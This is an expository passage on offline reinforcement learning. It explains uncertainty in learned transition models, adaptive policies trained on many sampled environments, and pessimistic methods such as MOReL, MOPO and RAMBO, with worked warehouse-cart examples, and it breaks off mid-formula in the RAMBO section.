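# Adaptive policies trained on many sampled environments, and how they handle uncertainty about the transition model

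## What a fixed dataset tells an agent and what it leaves unknown

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The agent usually learns by trial and error, but in offline reinforcement learning it learns from a fixed dataset of past interaction, such as a robot's logs or patients' treatment histories, and takes no actions of its own until training is over. No such dataset covers everything the agent could do, so the agent may have to act without knowing what its actions will lead to. One family of methods keeps the agent close to the situations that the data cover. Another trains it on many simulated environments that all fit the data, so that it can work out which one it is in once it starts to act.

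### States, actions and values

At each step the agent observes a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a reward, a number that scores the step. For a cart that delivers goods in a warehouse, the state might be its position and speed, the actions are to accelerate or brake, and the reward is high for quick deliveries and very low for collisions. The environment's transitions are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. An environment instance is one fully specified environment, with its own transitions and rewards.

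The agent does not have these transitions, but it can learn a transition model, a function (usually a neural network) that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Many papers use the term "world model" instead. That term also has broader uses, but *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning researchers often use it only for a learned transition function together with a reward predictor.

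A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A static, or Markov, policy depends only on the current state. An adaptive, or history-dependent, policy also depends on what the agent has observed so far at test time. For example, after one long skid, a cart with an adaptive policy could brake earlier for the rest of the day.

The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37%. The value function Q(s, a) is the average return that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and then keeps to its policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

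Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy picks there, and E is the average over chance outcomes. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next.

### Why many environments fit the same data

To do better than the behaviour in the dataset, a policy has to act differently from it. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. Standard machine learning methods assume that a model will face the same kind of inputs in use as in training, and a policy that improves on the dataset breaks that assumption by acting differently.

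A dataset's support is the set of states and actions it covers. Suppose the cart's logs contain only speeds up to 2 metres per second, and in them braking from 1 m/s slows the cart to about 0.5 m/s a moment later. In one possible environment, the brakes halve the cart's speed however fast it is going, so a cart at 4 m/s slows to 2. In another, the wheels lose their grip above 3 m/s, and the same cart slows only to 3.2. Both environments would have produced the same logs, so no analysis of the logs can determine which one the cart is in, even though the difference decides whether it stops before the shelf.

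Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) state this formally in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. The frequencies in the data determine the best-fitting model inside the dataset's support. Outside the support, that model is undefined, which leaves a set of plausible models that agree with one another on the data. A posterior assigns each of these models a probability given the dataset.

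The amount of data also varies within the support. The error in the observed frequencies shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of visits, so halving the error takes about four times as many visits. A state-action pair that appears twice in a million records is technically in the support, but the agent has little evidence about what follows it.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. More observation could remove it, so it is the only kind of uncertainty that gives an agent a reason to gather more data. The other kind, aleatoric uncertainty, is the randomness in the environment itself, which remains however much the agent observes. For example, someone who moves to a new street does not know when the bus comes. A week at the stop teaches them the timetable, but traffic still makes the bus a few minutes early or late.

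### Ensembles and disagreement

A single neural network gives a prediction for any input, including inputs far from its training data, and the prediction alone doesn't show how well the data support it. The usual remedy is to train an ensemble of transition models on the same dataset, using different random initializations or different random samples of the data.

Ni and colleagues build a large ensemble in a typical way. Each member is a network that takes a state and action and outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve over the next state and reward. The researchers give each network its own random initial weights and train it to assign high probability to the recorded outcomes, stopping when its error on held-out data no longer improves. They train 128 networks, keep the 100 with the lowest held-out error and freeze them before policy training starts. Earlier methods often used about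 five networks.

Training pulls all members towards the same answer wherever there are data. Elsewhere nothing pulls them together, and each network's extrapolation depends on its initial weights and the accidents of training. The spread of the members' predictions can therefore serve as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Ni and colleagues compute this disagreement as the standard deviation of the members' mean predictions. Take three models of the cart, each predicting its speed in metres per second just after it brakes:

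| | Braking from 1 m/s (inside the support) | Braking from 4 m/s (outside it) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.49 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Model C | 0.51 | 3.2 |
| Average | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Disagreement | 0.008 | 0.98 |

In the right-hand column, the deviations from the average are −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Their squares average 0.96, which has a square root of 0.98. Disagreement is about 120 times higher outside the support than inside it.

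The calculation uses only the means, so it separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose dusty patches on the floor make braking from 1 m/s vary by about 0.1 m/s from run to run. Each model can learn this variation and predict a spread of 0.1 around its mean. This spread is aleatoric uncertainty, and it leaves the disagreement between the means at 0.008. An estimate based on the predicted spreads would flag this place as uncertain even though the data cover it well.

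The method can miss errors because disagreement measures how much the models differ from one another, which may not match how far they are from the truth. If all three models had predicted 2.0 for the fast cart, disagreement would be zero, but the cart might still have skidded.

### How learning goes wrong outside the support

An agent can use the Bellman equation to learn values from recorded steps. For each step, it adds the reward to the discounted value that its current estimate assigns to the next state and action, then moves its estimate for the present step towards that sum. This is called bootstrapping because the agent builds new estimates partly from old ones.

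Value overestimation arises in offline training because of how the next action is chosen. The dataset supplies the next state, but the policy being trained picks the action there, and it may pick one that nobody tried. The data then has no outcome to check that action's estimated value against. The policy also picks actions because their estimated values are high, which favors overestimates. Suppose four untested actions are each worth 10, and their estimates are 7, 9, 11 and 13. The estimates are correct on average, but a policy that takes the action with the highest estimate gives the state a value of 13, and bootstrapping passes the excess of 3, slightly discounted, back to every state that leads there.

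An agent that can act in the environment corrects such errors by trying the overrated action and seeing a poor result. An offline agent cannot do this, and Levine and colleagues explain that the errors accumulate with each round of training. They reproduce an experiment in which soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for online learning, was trained on a fixed dataset from a simulated running robot. The policy's real return first rose and then fell sharply during training. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, which suggests that it was not ordinary overfitting.

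A transition model partly makes up for actions missing from the dataset by predicting their consequences, which lets the agent practise on imagined sequences called rollouts. Each rollout starts from a recorded state. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state and reward, and this repeats for a number of steps called the horizon.

Rollouts from a learned model also suffer from compounding error. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so a small early mistake puts the rollout in a slightly wrong state, from which the model makes a larger mistake. If errors grow by 10% a step, an initial error of 0.01 passes 1 within 50 steps. Errors grow faster when a mistake carries the rollout outside the support of the data, where the model's predictions are already poor. In 2026, Zidan and colleagues listed compounding prediction errors among the persistent challenges for world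 models.

The same thing happens to policies. Levine and colleagues consider an agent that copies correct decisions from a dataset and errs on a fraction ε of the states the data cover. Over H steps, the best available upper bound on its total mistakes grows with H²ε, because one mistake can take it into unfamiliar states where it keeps making more. If it could also collect correct decisions for the states it reaches itself, the bound would grow only with Hε. For ε = 0.001 and H = 100, H²ε is 10 and Hε is 0.1.

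Policy training also tends to produce policies that exploit a model's mistakes. Model A in the table predicts that a cart braking from 4 m/s slows to 0.8 m/s. A policy trained only in Model A, with a reward for fast delivery, will learn to drive at 4 m/s and brake late, because that earns the most reward in that model. If the real cart slows only to 3.2 m/s, it hits the shelf. Training reinforces any behaviour with a high predicted reward, even when the prediction is high only because the model is wrong.

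### The D4RL datasets

Most experiments in this field use the public benchmark D4RL (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020). Its best-known part consists of three simulated robots that must learn to move forward: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner; Hopper, which has a single leg; and Walker2d, a two-legged walker. A state is a list of 11 or 17 numbers, an action is a list of 3 or 6, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. Each robot comes with four main datasets, which differ in who or what controlled the robot during recording.

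| Dataset | Source of the data | Recorded steps per robot (original release) |
|---|---|---|
| random | A policy with random initial weights and no training | 1 million |
| medium | A policy from soft actor-critic training that the researchers stopped early | 1 million |
| medium-replay | Everything recorded during training up to the medium level | About 100,000 to 200,000 |
| medium-expert | Equal parts expert and weaker data | 2 million |

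Quality and coverage vary separately across these datasets. The medium data come from one fairly competent policy and record little besides its behaviour, so Ni and colleagues class them as narrow. They class medium-replay and medium-expert as moderate in coverage because these mix policies of different skill. The random data contain almost no competent movement, so a policy confined to the recorded behaviour has little to gain from them.

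Researchers report results as normalised scores:

normalised score = 100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score)

Scores are normalized so that an agent taking uniformly random actions gets 0 and an expert policy, trained online with soft actor-critic, gets 100. If the random agent earned 300 points and the expert 3,300, an agent with 2,700 points would score 80. Some scores exceed 100, with some around 120, because the experts are good but not optimal.

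Fu and colleagues say the benchmark does not explore randomness in the environment in depth, so it is a weak test of whether a method can tell epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They also warn against tuning a method's settings by running it in the simulator, because a truly offline user could not do that and the resulting scores are too optimistic. The practice remains common. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings per dataset this way, and the methods they compare against were also tuned this way.

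### Avoid the unknown, or find out?

A toy experiment by Ni and colleagues compares avoiding an untested action with trying it. The dataset holds 1,000 pulls of a two-armed slot machine, all of the first arm, which pays out half the time. The predictions of an ensemble trained on these data differed about ten times as much for the second arm as for the first. When the researchers subtracted a large enough penalty for these differences from the predicted rewards, the agent stayed with the first arm in every test. Without the penalty, training across the ensemble's whole range of predictions produced an agent that briefly tried the second arm and then settled on the better one. It earned slightly less than the cautious agent when the second arm was worse, and clearly more when it was better.

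An agent can gain much more than it loses by testing the second arm. The cautious agent expects 50 payouts from 100 pulls. Suppose another agent spends ten pulls on the second arm, then uses the better arm for the other 90. It expects 48 payouts in total if the second arm pays out 30% of the time, and 70 if that arm pays out 70% of the time.

Probing means taking an uncertain action partly to learn which environment is the real one. It carries little risk on a slot machine, where a bad choice wastes only one pull, but a cart that tests its brakes at 4 m/s may not get a second try. A slot machine also has no transitions to model, so errors cannot compound and a policy cannot exploit a faulty rollout. For problems that do have these difficulties, researchers disagree about whether an agent should avoid what it does not know or prepare to find out.

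## Training one policy on many sampled environments

An agent can learn to identify which environment it is in by practising in many of them beforehand. Most methods for this come from robotics, where researchers train policies in simulators that never quite match the real machine. They create the practice environments by varying the simulator's settings. When an agent has only a fixed dataset, its practice environments have to come from the data, for example by treating each member of an ensemble of learned transition models as one environment, but the training loop is the same.

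### The training loop

Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw an environment instance M from a chosen probability distribution p(M).
2. Run one or more episodes in M. The policy receives the states, and in some methods its own past actions and rewards, but nothing that identifies M.
3. Adjust the policy's weights so that actions followed by high returns become more likely.
4. Clear the policy's memory, if it has one, and draw a new instance.

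A single policy has to serve all the instances, and training maximizes its average return over the draws:

J(π) = E_M [ E_τ [ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ] ]

The inner average, E_τ, is policy π's mean return in one instance, taken over the possible sequences of events τ. The outer average, E_M, averages those mean returns over the instances drawn from p(M).

Suppose a warehouse cart's brakes grip at high speed in half the sampled environments and slip in the other half. Driving fast earns 10 points if the brakes grip and loses 20 if they slip, because the cart hits a shelf. Driving slowly earns 4 either way. The cart can also test its brakes along a clear stretch of floor, for a penalty of 1 point.

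| Behaviour | Brakes grip | Brakes slip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| Always slow | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Test, then choose a speed | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Know the brakes from the start | 10 | 4 | 7 |

The best a static policy can do here is compromise by driving slowly everywhere. It can't use the result of a brake test, because the cart's position and speed a minute later don't show how the brakes behaved. An adaptive policy can use the result, and it earns most of the reward that a fully informed driver would.

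The policy learns to test first only because testing raises the average return. The objective has no separate reward for identifying the instance. If driving slowly were best in both carts, the same training would produce a policy that never adapts. The result also depends on how often each kind of cart is sampled. If only 1% of the carts had slipping brakes, always driving fast would average 9.7 and testing first would average 8.9, so the trained policy would skip the test and occasionally crash.

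### Randomized simulators

*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) tests the idea that, with enough variety in a simulator, the real world will look to the model like one more variation. The paper trains an object detector, not a policy, on crude simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. Although none of the textures was realistic, the detector located objects on a real table to within about 1.5 cm on average.

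The same group then randomized physics. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target. At the start of each simulated episode, the researchers drew new values for 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. The ranges were wide, with joint damping varying from a fifth to 20 times its default value. The researchers did little to match the simulator to the real arm, and the two moved visibly differently when given the same commands.

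Their main policy was a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next. During training, the value function received the true parameters as an input but the policy did not. This gave the policy better feedback without making it depend on information that the real arm could not supply. The researchers compared it with policies that had less memory or no randomization:

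| Policy | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, randomized training | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions, randomized training | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Current state only, randomized training | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Current state only, no randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomization made a larger difference than memory, since the arm never succeeded without it. The evidence that memory helped is weaker because there were few real trials. The recurrent policy failed 3 times in 28 and the static policy 4 times in 12, and a gap at least that large would arise about one time in ten if memory made no difference.

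### Estimating the hidden parameters

In a simulator, researchers know the numbers that define the hidden instance, so they can also train a separate network to estimate them. In *Preparing for the Unknown* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2017), a "universal policy" takes the state and the physical parameters as inputs and learns to act well for any parameter values. A second network then learns to predict the parameters from the current state and the last three steps. This method is called online system identification, since the estimate updates continually while the robot moves.

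At first, the universal policy performed much worse with the estimator's predictions than with the true parameters. The estimator had trained only on movements that the policy produced when given the true parameters. In use, its errors compounded, because each wrong estimate led to movements unlike any in the training data. Yu and colleagues fixed this by running the policy on the estimator's predictions, recording the resulting movements and retraining the estimator to predict the true parameters from them. After three to five rounds, the policy performed nearly as well with the estimator's predictions as with the true parameters.

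They also tested a one-legged hopper on a track with a stretch of different friction in the middle. During training, friction had stayed constant within each episode. The hopper with the estimator still coped about as well as one that received the true friction at every step, and better than one whose friction input stayed at its initial value. All of these tests were in simulation, and the estimator never predicted more than four numbers.

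Rapid motor adaptation (*RMA*; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) trains a walking policy for a four-legged robot that relies on a compressed description of the robot's situation. Training has two phases, a pattern often known as teacher and student. In the first phase, an encoder network takes 17 numbers that describe the simulated situation, such as friction, payload and the strength of each motor, and compresses them into eight numbers for the policy. The encoder and policy train together on the walking reward, so the eight numbers come to represent whatever changes how the robot should walk. In the second phase, another network learns to estimate the same eight numbers from the last half-second of states and actions. This network trains on movements that result from its own imperfect estimates.

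Kumar and colleagues tested the adaptive policy in simulation on parameter ranges slightly wider than those in training, with a 1% chance at each step that the parameters would change. It succeeded in 73.5% of episodes. A policy trained on the same variety of environments but given no estimate of the eight numbers succeeded in 62.4%, and one given their true values succeeded in 76.2%. Estimating the numbers from half a second of history therefore gave about 80% of the improvement that the true values gave. On the physical robot, the adaptive policy crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs.

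A version that estimated all the physical parameters directly succeeded in 56.5% of episodes, fewer than the policy with no estimate. Different combinations of parameters can have the same effect on the robot's movements. No estimator can tell such combinations apart, and the robot can choose its next step without knowing which one is correct.

Neither of these methods gives a policy a reason to probe, because the policy receives the true dynamics parameters (or a compressed form of them) during its main training. In the cart example, it would learn the last row of the table but not the test. At deployment, the estimator has only the evidence that ordinary movement produces. That is plenty for a walking robot, because every step depends on friction and weight. But a cart that has been driving slowly may have produced no evidence about how its brakes work at 4 m/s.

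### Policies that learn how to explore

A policy can learn to test its environment if it isn't told during training which environment it is in and has enough time to benefit from what it finds. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trains a recurrent network this way. The network receives the state, its previous action, the reward and a signal that marks the end of an episode. It spends several episodes in each sampled environment, and its memory resets only when the environment changes. Training maximizes the total reward over all the episodes in an environment, so a poor first episode is worthwhile if it improves the later ones enough to make up for it.

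The method's name stands for reinforcement learning squared, because one learning process produces another. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes learning at two speeds. Slow learning changes the network's weights across many instances, while fast learning changes only the contents of its memory within one instance. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the agent stores everything it learns about a new environment in that memory. Researchers often call this in-context reinforcement learning, especially when the network is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models.

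Duan and colleagues first tried slot machines with several arms and random payout rates. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the trained network collected 83.5 payouts on average, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index, a classic strategy derived by hand for this problem. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected only 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same network caught up when it was trained to copy the Gittins strategy's choices, so it was capable of the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had not produced it.

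They then tested the method in mazes that the agent saw only through camera images. The agent trained on 1,000 combinations of maze layout and target position, with two episodes in each, and was tested on 1,000 new ones. In the best training run, the average successful path was 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so the agent was using what it had seen, though not reliably. Sometimes it searched again for a target that it had already reached, and results varied greatly between training runs with different initial weights. When the researchers let it continue for a third, fourth and fifth episode, which it had never done in training, paths lengthened slightly, to between 42 and 44 steps.

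### Learned beliefs

A recurrent policy's memory can hold anything that helps it earn reward, and it is hard to tell from outside what the agent has worked out. Another approach makes the agent's uncertainty explicit. A belief assigns a probability to each possible instance, starting from the posterior given the training data or, in a simulator, from p(M). After each step, the agent updates it with Bayes' rule:

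new belief in M ∝ old belief in M × probability of the observed next state and reward if M is real

If gripping and slipping brakes are considered equally probable at first, and a test gives a result 20 times as likely with slipping brakes, the probability that the cart has slipping brakes rises from 50% to 20/21, or about 95%.

Adding an agent's belief about its environment to the state turns the problem of acting in an unknown environment into an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an environment with states, actions and rewards. This is called a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and its best policy is called Bayes-optimal. That policy gathers information exactly when doing so raises its expected return over the remaining time. Computing it exactly is infeasible for all but tiny problems, because the agent would have to plan over every belief it might hold.

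VariBAD, from Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, learns an approximation with three parts. An encoder, which is a recurrent network, reads the history so far and outputs a belief b, in the form of a bell curve over a short list of numbers m that stands for the instance. A decoder takes m and predicts states and rewards. The policy takes the current state and the belief, including its spread, so it can act differently when the belief is still vague. The encoder and decoder train on this quantity at each step t:

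ELBO(t) = E[ log p(τ | m) ] − KL( bₜ ‖ bₜ₋₁ )

In the first term, m comes from the current belief bₜ, and τ is the whole sequence of states and rewards in that instance, including those after step t. The term is high when the belief lets the decoder predict both what has happened and what is still to come. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the belief has moved since the previous step. Subtracting it means that the belief should shift only as far as the new evidence improves the predictions. The full objective adds the policy's return J, with a weight λ that balances the two goals:

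L = E_M [ J + λ Σₜ ELBO(t) ]

Zintgraf and colleagues found that they could train the policy separately from the encoder and decoder, which was faster and avoided balancing their training objectives. The decoder is used only during training. Without the decoder and its objective, the method reduces to that of Duan and colleagues.

The clearest test of VariBAD is a 5 × 5 grid with a goal the agent cannot see. Each episode lasts 15 steps, and the agent earns 1 point for every step on the goal and loses 0.1 for every other step. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells without repeating any, and from the second episode it performs as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. Posterior sampling, a popular shortcut, picks one possible goal at random, goes straight there, and picks again if it was wrong. It revisits many cells and needed about six episodes to match the informed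 agent. VariBAD, averaged over 20 training runs, did so from the third. Its decoder's predicted rewards tracked the search, dropping to zero in each cell the agent had visited, and the spread of its belief collapsed once the agent found the goal.

VariBAD and RL² both adapted within the first episode on simulated running tasks where the robot had to discover, for example, which direction earned reward. Three other methods needed several episodes, though they were not designed to do well in the first one.

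### Long memories and planning since 2025

Recent work has greatly increased the number of sampled environments and the length of the policy's memory. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. The policy is a transformer that receives no description of the body it controls. A six-layer version can use up to 896 past steps, or about 18 seconds, whereas earlier walking policies typically used a few hundred milliseconds. The policy also keeps its memory after a fall. During training, each robot gets a random amount of practice time, in which it can fall and restart any number of times before a final attempt.

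The researchers tested the policy in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set, and measured how far each moved towards a goal on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy averaged 0.96 with no practice and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Policies trained specifically for each robot averaged 0.99. A transformer that could look back only 64 steps averaged 0.78, even though it received the robot's body measurements. On TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, this short-memory transformer scored 0.07, while the long-memory policy scored 0.87 at first and 0.96 after practice.

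Liu and colleagues also trained an older type of recurrent network under the same conditions, and it averaged only 0.37. This comparison tests the architecture more than the length of the memory, but it suggests that networks like those of 2016 cannot handle such a wide range of instances. In a hardware test, a robot standing on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third. Covering this range takes about 500 times as much computation as a policy for a single robot.

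*VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) adds planning to learned beliefs. Its method, VariBASeD, uses a learned model to simulate several possible futures before each action. Each future has its own belief, which changes as simulated observations arrive, so the planner can account for what an action would reveal. The method keeps the more promising futures, discards others and trains the policy to imitate the actions the planner prefers.

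The results so far cover two small problems, with 30 training runs for each setting. In a grid with an unknown goal, looking four steps ahead with 32 imagined futures worked much better than looking one step ahead with eight. In a task where the agent searched for the best value of an unknown function, more imagined futures made performance slightly worse. De Vries and colleagues suggest that using fewer in this task adds useful randomness and keeps the agent from settling too early. Their version of RL² did not learn either task, which they acknowledge may be due to poor tuning. Since the original RL² learned to navigate mazes in 2016, the failure of their version is weak evidence that planning is better.

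### What decides whether the training carries over

The real environment has to be close enough to the ones in training. Bayes' rule multiplies an environment's prior probability by the likelihood of the observations, so an environment that starts at zero probability stays there whatever the agent observes. Peng and colleagues measured the effect of gaps in the training range by removing one kind of variation at a time during training and testing the recurrent policy on the real arm. Its success rate fell from 89% to 64% with fixed arm masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed delay between actions and 25% without sensor noise. Leaving out variation in delay or sensor noise did the most damage, and both are easy to overlook when listing how a simulator might differ from a real robot.

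Zintgraf and colleagues warn that outside the training range, an adaptive policy's belief update will be wrong, and the policy won't have learned how to act on beliefs unlike those it trained with. But policies do not always fail there. Yu and colleagues trained a cart to swing up and balance poles of 20 to 80 cm, then tested it with poles of up to 1.4 m. The policy did better with the estimator's output than with the true parameters. Yu and colleagues suggest that the estimator's output switched the policy between behaviours it had already learned, whereas the true values were inputs it had never received. LocoFormer's policy walked on stilts and on three legs, although its training included neither.

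The number of different instances matters as well as their range. With too few, a network can learn the right behaviour for each one without learning to recognize a new one. Tobin and colleagues kept the number of training images fixed at 10,000 and found that accuracy on real images dropped sharply when they used fewer than 1,000 textures. The number needed depends on how much the instances vary. Two are enough if the robot only has to discover whether to run forwards or backwards. The ensembles of five to 100 models in offline reinforcement learning are small compared with 1,000 mazes or 100,000 robots.

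The policy's memory has to last from when evidence appears until the agent can use it. Half a second of memory is enough to detect a slippery floor, but a robot that learns from a fall needs to carry that information into its next attempt. Similarly, if every training episode ends too soon for the agent to benefit from what it discovers, training favours a policy that doesn't look for that information.

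A researcher with a simulator can correct most of these problems by widening a range or drawing more instances. With a fixed dataset, the range depends on how the ensemble's members happen to extrapolate. If every member predicts that the cart can stop from 4 m/s, the policy never trains on a cart that skids, so training gives it no incentive to test the brakes.

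## The case for avoiding regions where the model is uncertain

With a fixed dataset, there is no way to widen the range of sampled environments enough to be sure it includes the real one. Pessimists conclude that a policy should stay where its models can be trusted. During training, they treat actions with uncertain outcomes as bad, so that the finished policy has little reason to take them. They argue that an offline agent cannot find out whether an untested action is worse than a familiar one until it is in use, when a mistake may have serious consequences. This argument does not require untested actions to usually be worse.

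### Why pessimists distrust the model

An offline agent cannot correct its model by acting. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) point out in *MOPO* that online, a model's errors can even be useful because they drive exploration. Many online algorithms encourage exploration by adding a bonus to the value of uncertain actions. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) subtract the bonus instead, so that uncertain actions are valued less.

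A policy can exploit its model's mistakes even when the model is accurate on average, since one badly overrated action in a thousand can be enough. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) saw signs of this in *MOReL* when they trained policies in a learned model with no safeguards. The policies at first did about as well as earlier offline methods, but on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, their returns in the real environment could fall quickly after a few hundred more rounds of training in the model.

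Yu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 12 D4RL datasets. Training in an unpenalised model gave an average normalised score of 23.5, and adding a penalty for uncertainty raised it to 36.7. The penalty helped on 11 of the 12 datasets but cut the score on Hopper medium-expert from 56.0 to 23.7.

### MOReL: a hard threshold

MOReL divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. In its theoretical form, a pair is known only if the model's predicted distribution of next states is guaranteed to be within a total variation distance α of the real one. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of next states.

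Nobody can compute that distance without the real environment, so the practical version uses disagreement. Kidambi and colleagues train four models and take the largest gap between any two of their predictions:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖ fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a) ‖

Here fᵢ(s, a) is model i's predicted next state. If the gap exceeds a chosen threshold, the pair counts as unknown. The researchers then build a pessimistic version of the environment, in which known pairs behave as the model predicts and unknown pairs lead to an extra state called HALT. The agent can never leave HALT and receives a reward of −κ at every step there. Any standard algorithm can then train a policy in this environment.

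A policy's return in the pessimistic environment is approximately a lower bound on its real return. Leaving aside errors in the starting state, it can exceed the real return by at most 2γR·α/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward. This bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 it equals 19,800 × R × α, while all possible returns lie between −100R and 100R, so an α of just 0.01 allows an error almost as large as that whole range. In the experiments, however, returns in the pessimistic environment tracked real returns closely and never exceeded them by much.

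### MOPO: a penalty in proportion to uncertainty

MOPO leaves the predicted transitions alone and changes the reward:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

The function u(s, a) estimates the model's error, and λ sets the weight of that estimate. The formula comes from a lower bound on the true return, which Yu and colleagues derive in three steps.

They begin with the harm that one wrong prediction does. Let V be the policy's true value function, and let G(s, a) be the average V of the next states the model predicts, minus the average V of the next states the real environment would produce. If G is positive, the model is too optimistic about that action. Adding up these differences along the model's rollouts gives the exact error in the predicted return:

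return in the model − true return = γ E[ G(s₀, a₀) + γ G(s₁, a₁) + γ² G(s₂, a₂) + … ]

V is unknown, but it cannot be larger than R/(1 − γ). The size of G is therefore at most R/(1 − γ) times the distance between the predicted and real distributions of next states. Finally, suppose that u(s, a) is never smaller than that distance. Then, with λ = γR/(1 − γ),

true return ≥ E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ u(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

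The right-hand side is the policy's return in the penalised model, so a policy that scores well there must do at least that well in reality. The trained policy π̂ also satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ ε(π) for every policy π

where J is the true return and ε(π) is the discounted sum of u along π's rollouts in the model. The guarantee is strong compared with policies that stay where the model is accurate, including the one that produced the data. It is weak compared with a brilliant policy that passes through unknown territory.

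The practical version of MOPO departs from this theory. It sets u to the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts for the outcome. Yu and colleagues say that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they treat λ as a setting to tune. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 overview, describes MOPO-style methods as typically measuring uncertainty by ensemble disagreement. However, the original method does not compare the models' predictions with one another, and the predicted standard deviation it uses is mainly an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

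Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VIPO*, tested whether MOPO's uncertainty measure responds to missing data. They picked 1,000 steps from a Walker2d dataset of about 300,000, found some 50,000 steps close to them, and retrained the models after deleting different fractions of those nearby steps, from none to all. The measure should have risen as they deleted more steps, but it hardly changed.

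### One transition in both methods

The warehouse cart can brake from 1 m/s, or drive at 4 m/s and brake from there. The logs cover only the slow option. Suppose the models predict a reward of 3 for the fast option and 1 for the slow one, and a next-state value of 50 for both. With γ = 0.99, the fast option is worth 3 + 0.99 × 50 = 52.5 and the slow one 50.5, so a policy with no safeguard drives fast.

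The three models predict speeds of 0.8, 2.0 and 3.2 m/s after fast braking. The largest gap between these predictions is 2.4 m/s, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so MOReL sends the cart to HALT. If κ is 3, the cart collects its reward of 3 and then loses 3 at every step forever, for a discounted return of 3 − 0.99 × 300 = −294.

Suppose λ is 5 and the largest standard deviation any model predicts is 0.6 m/s for fast braking and 0.1 m/s for slow braking. MOPO's penalised rewards are then 3 − 5 × 0.6 = 0 for fast braking and 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for slow braking.

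| | Brake from 1 m/s | Brake from 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Value with no safeguard | 50.5 | 52.5 |
| Largest gap between models | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| Value under MOReL | 50.5 | −294 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Value under MOPO | 50.0 | 49.5 |

Both methods now favour slow driving, but MOPO does so by a small margin. Under MOPO, the cart would still drive fast if λ were below 4, or if a shortcut raised the value of the next state from 50 to 60. Yu and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, because a policy can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. MOReL rules out even one step above the threshold, however valuable the states that follow.

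Both methods let the policy go beyond recorded behaviour. Yu and colleagues took data from a HalfCheetah robot learning to run and changed the reward so that it also had to jump. MOPO's policy earned a return of 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode and 2,971 for training without the penalty. Methods that keep the policy close to the recorded actions reached 1,070 at most. In a second task, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle to the direction in the data. MOPO earned 2,531 and the unpenalised version 14. Pessimists can therefore argue that a penalty makes it safer to go beyond the data, because the policy does so only where the model seems reliable.

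### RAMBO: training against a hostile model

Penalties and thresholds depend on a good estimate of uncertainty. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, avoid the need for one by turning training into a game between the policy and the model. The policy tries to raise its return and the model tries to lower it, while still fitting the data. In its ideal form the problem is

max over policies π, min over models T in the plausible set, of the return of π in T

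The plausible set contains every model that is close, on average over the dataset, to the model that best fits the data. A plausible model can predict anything outside the dataset's support.

RAMBO approximates this game. It first fits an ensemble to the data in the usual way. It then alternates between training the policy on short rollouts, of two or five steps, and adjusting the model to reduce

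λ V − E[ log T(s′, r | s, a) ]

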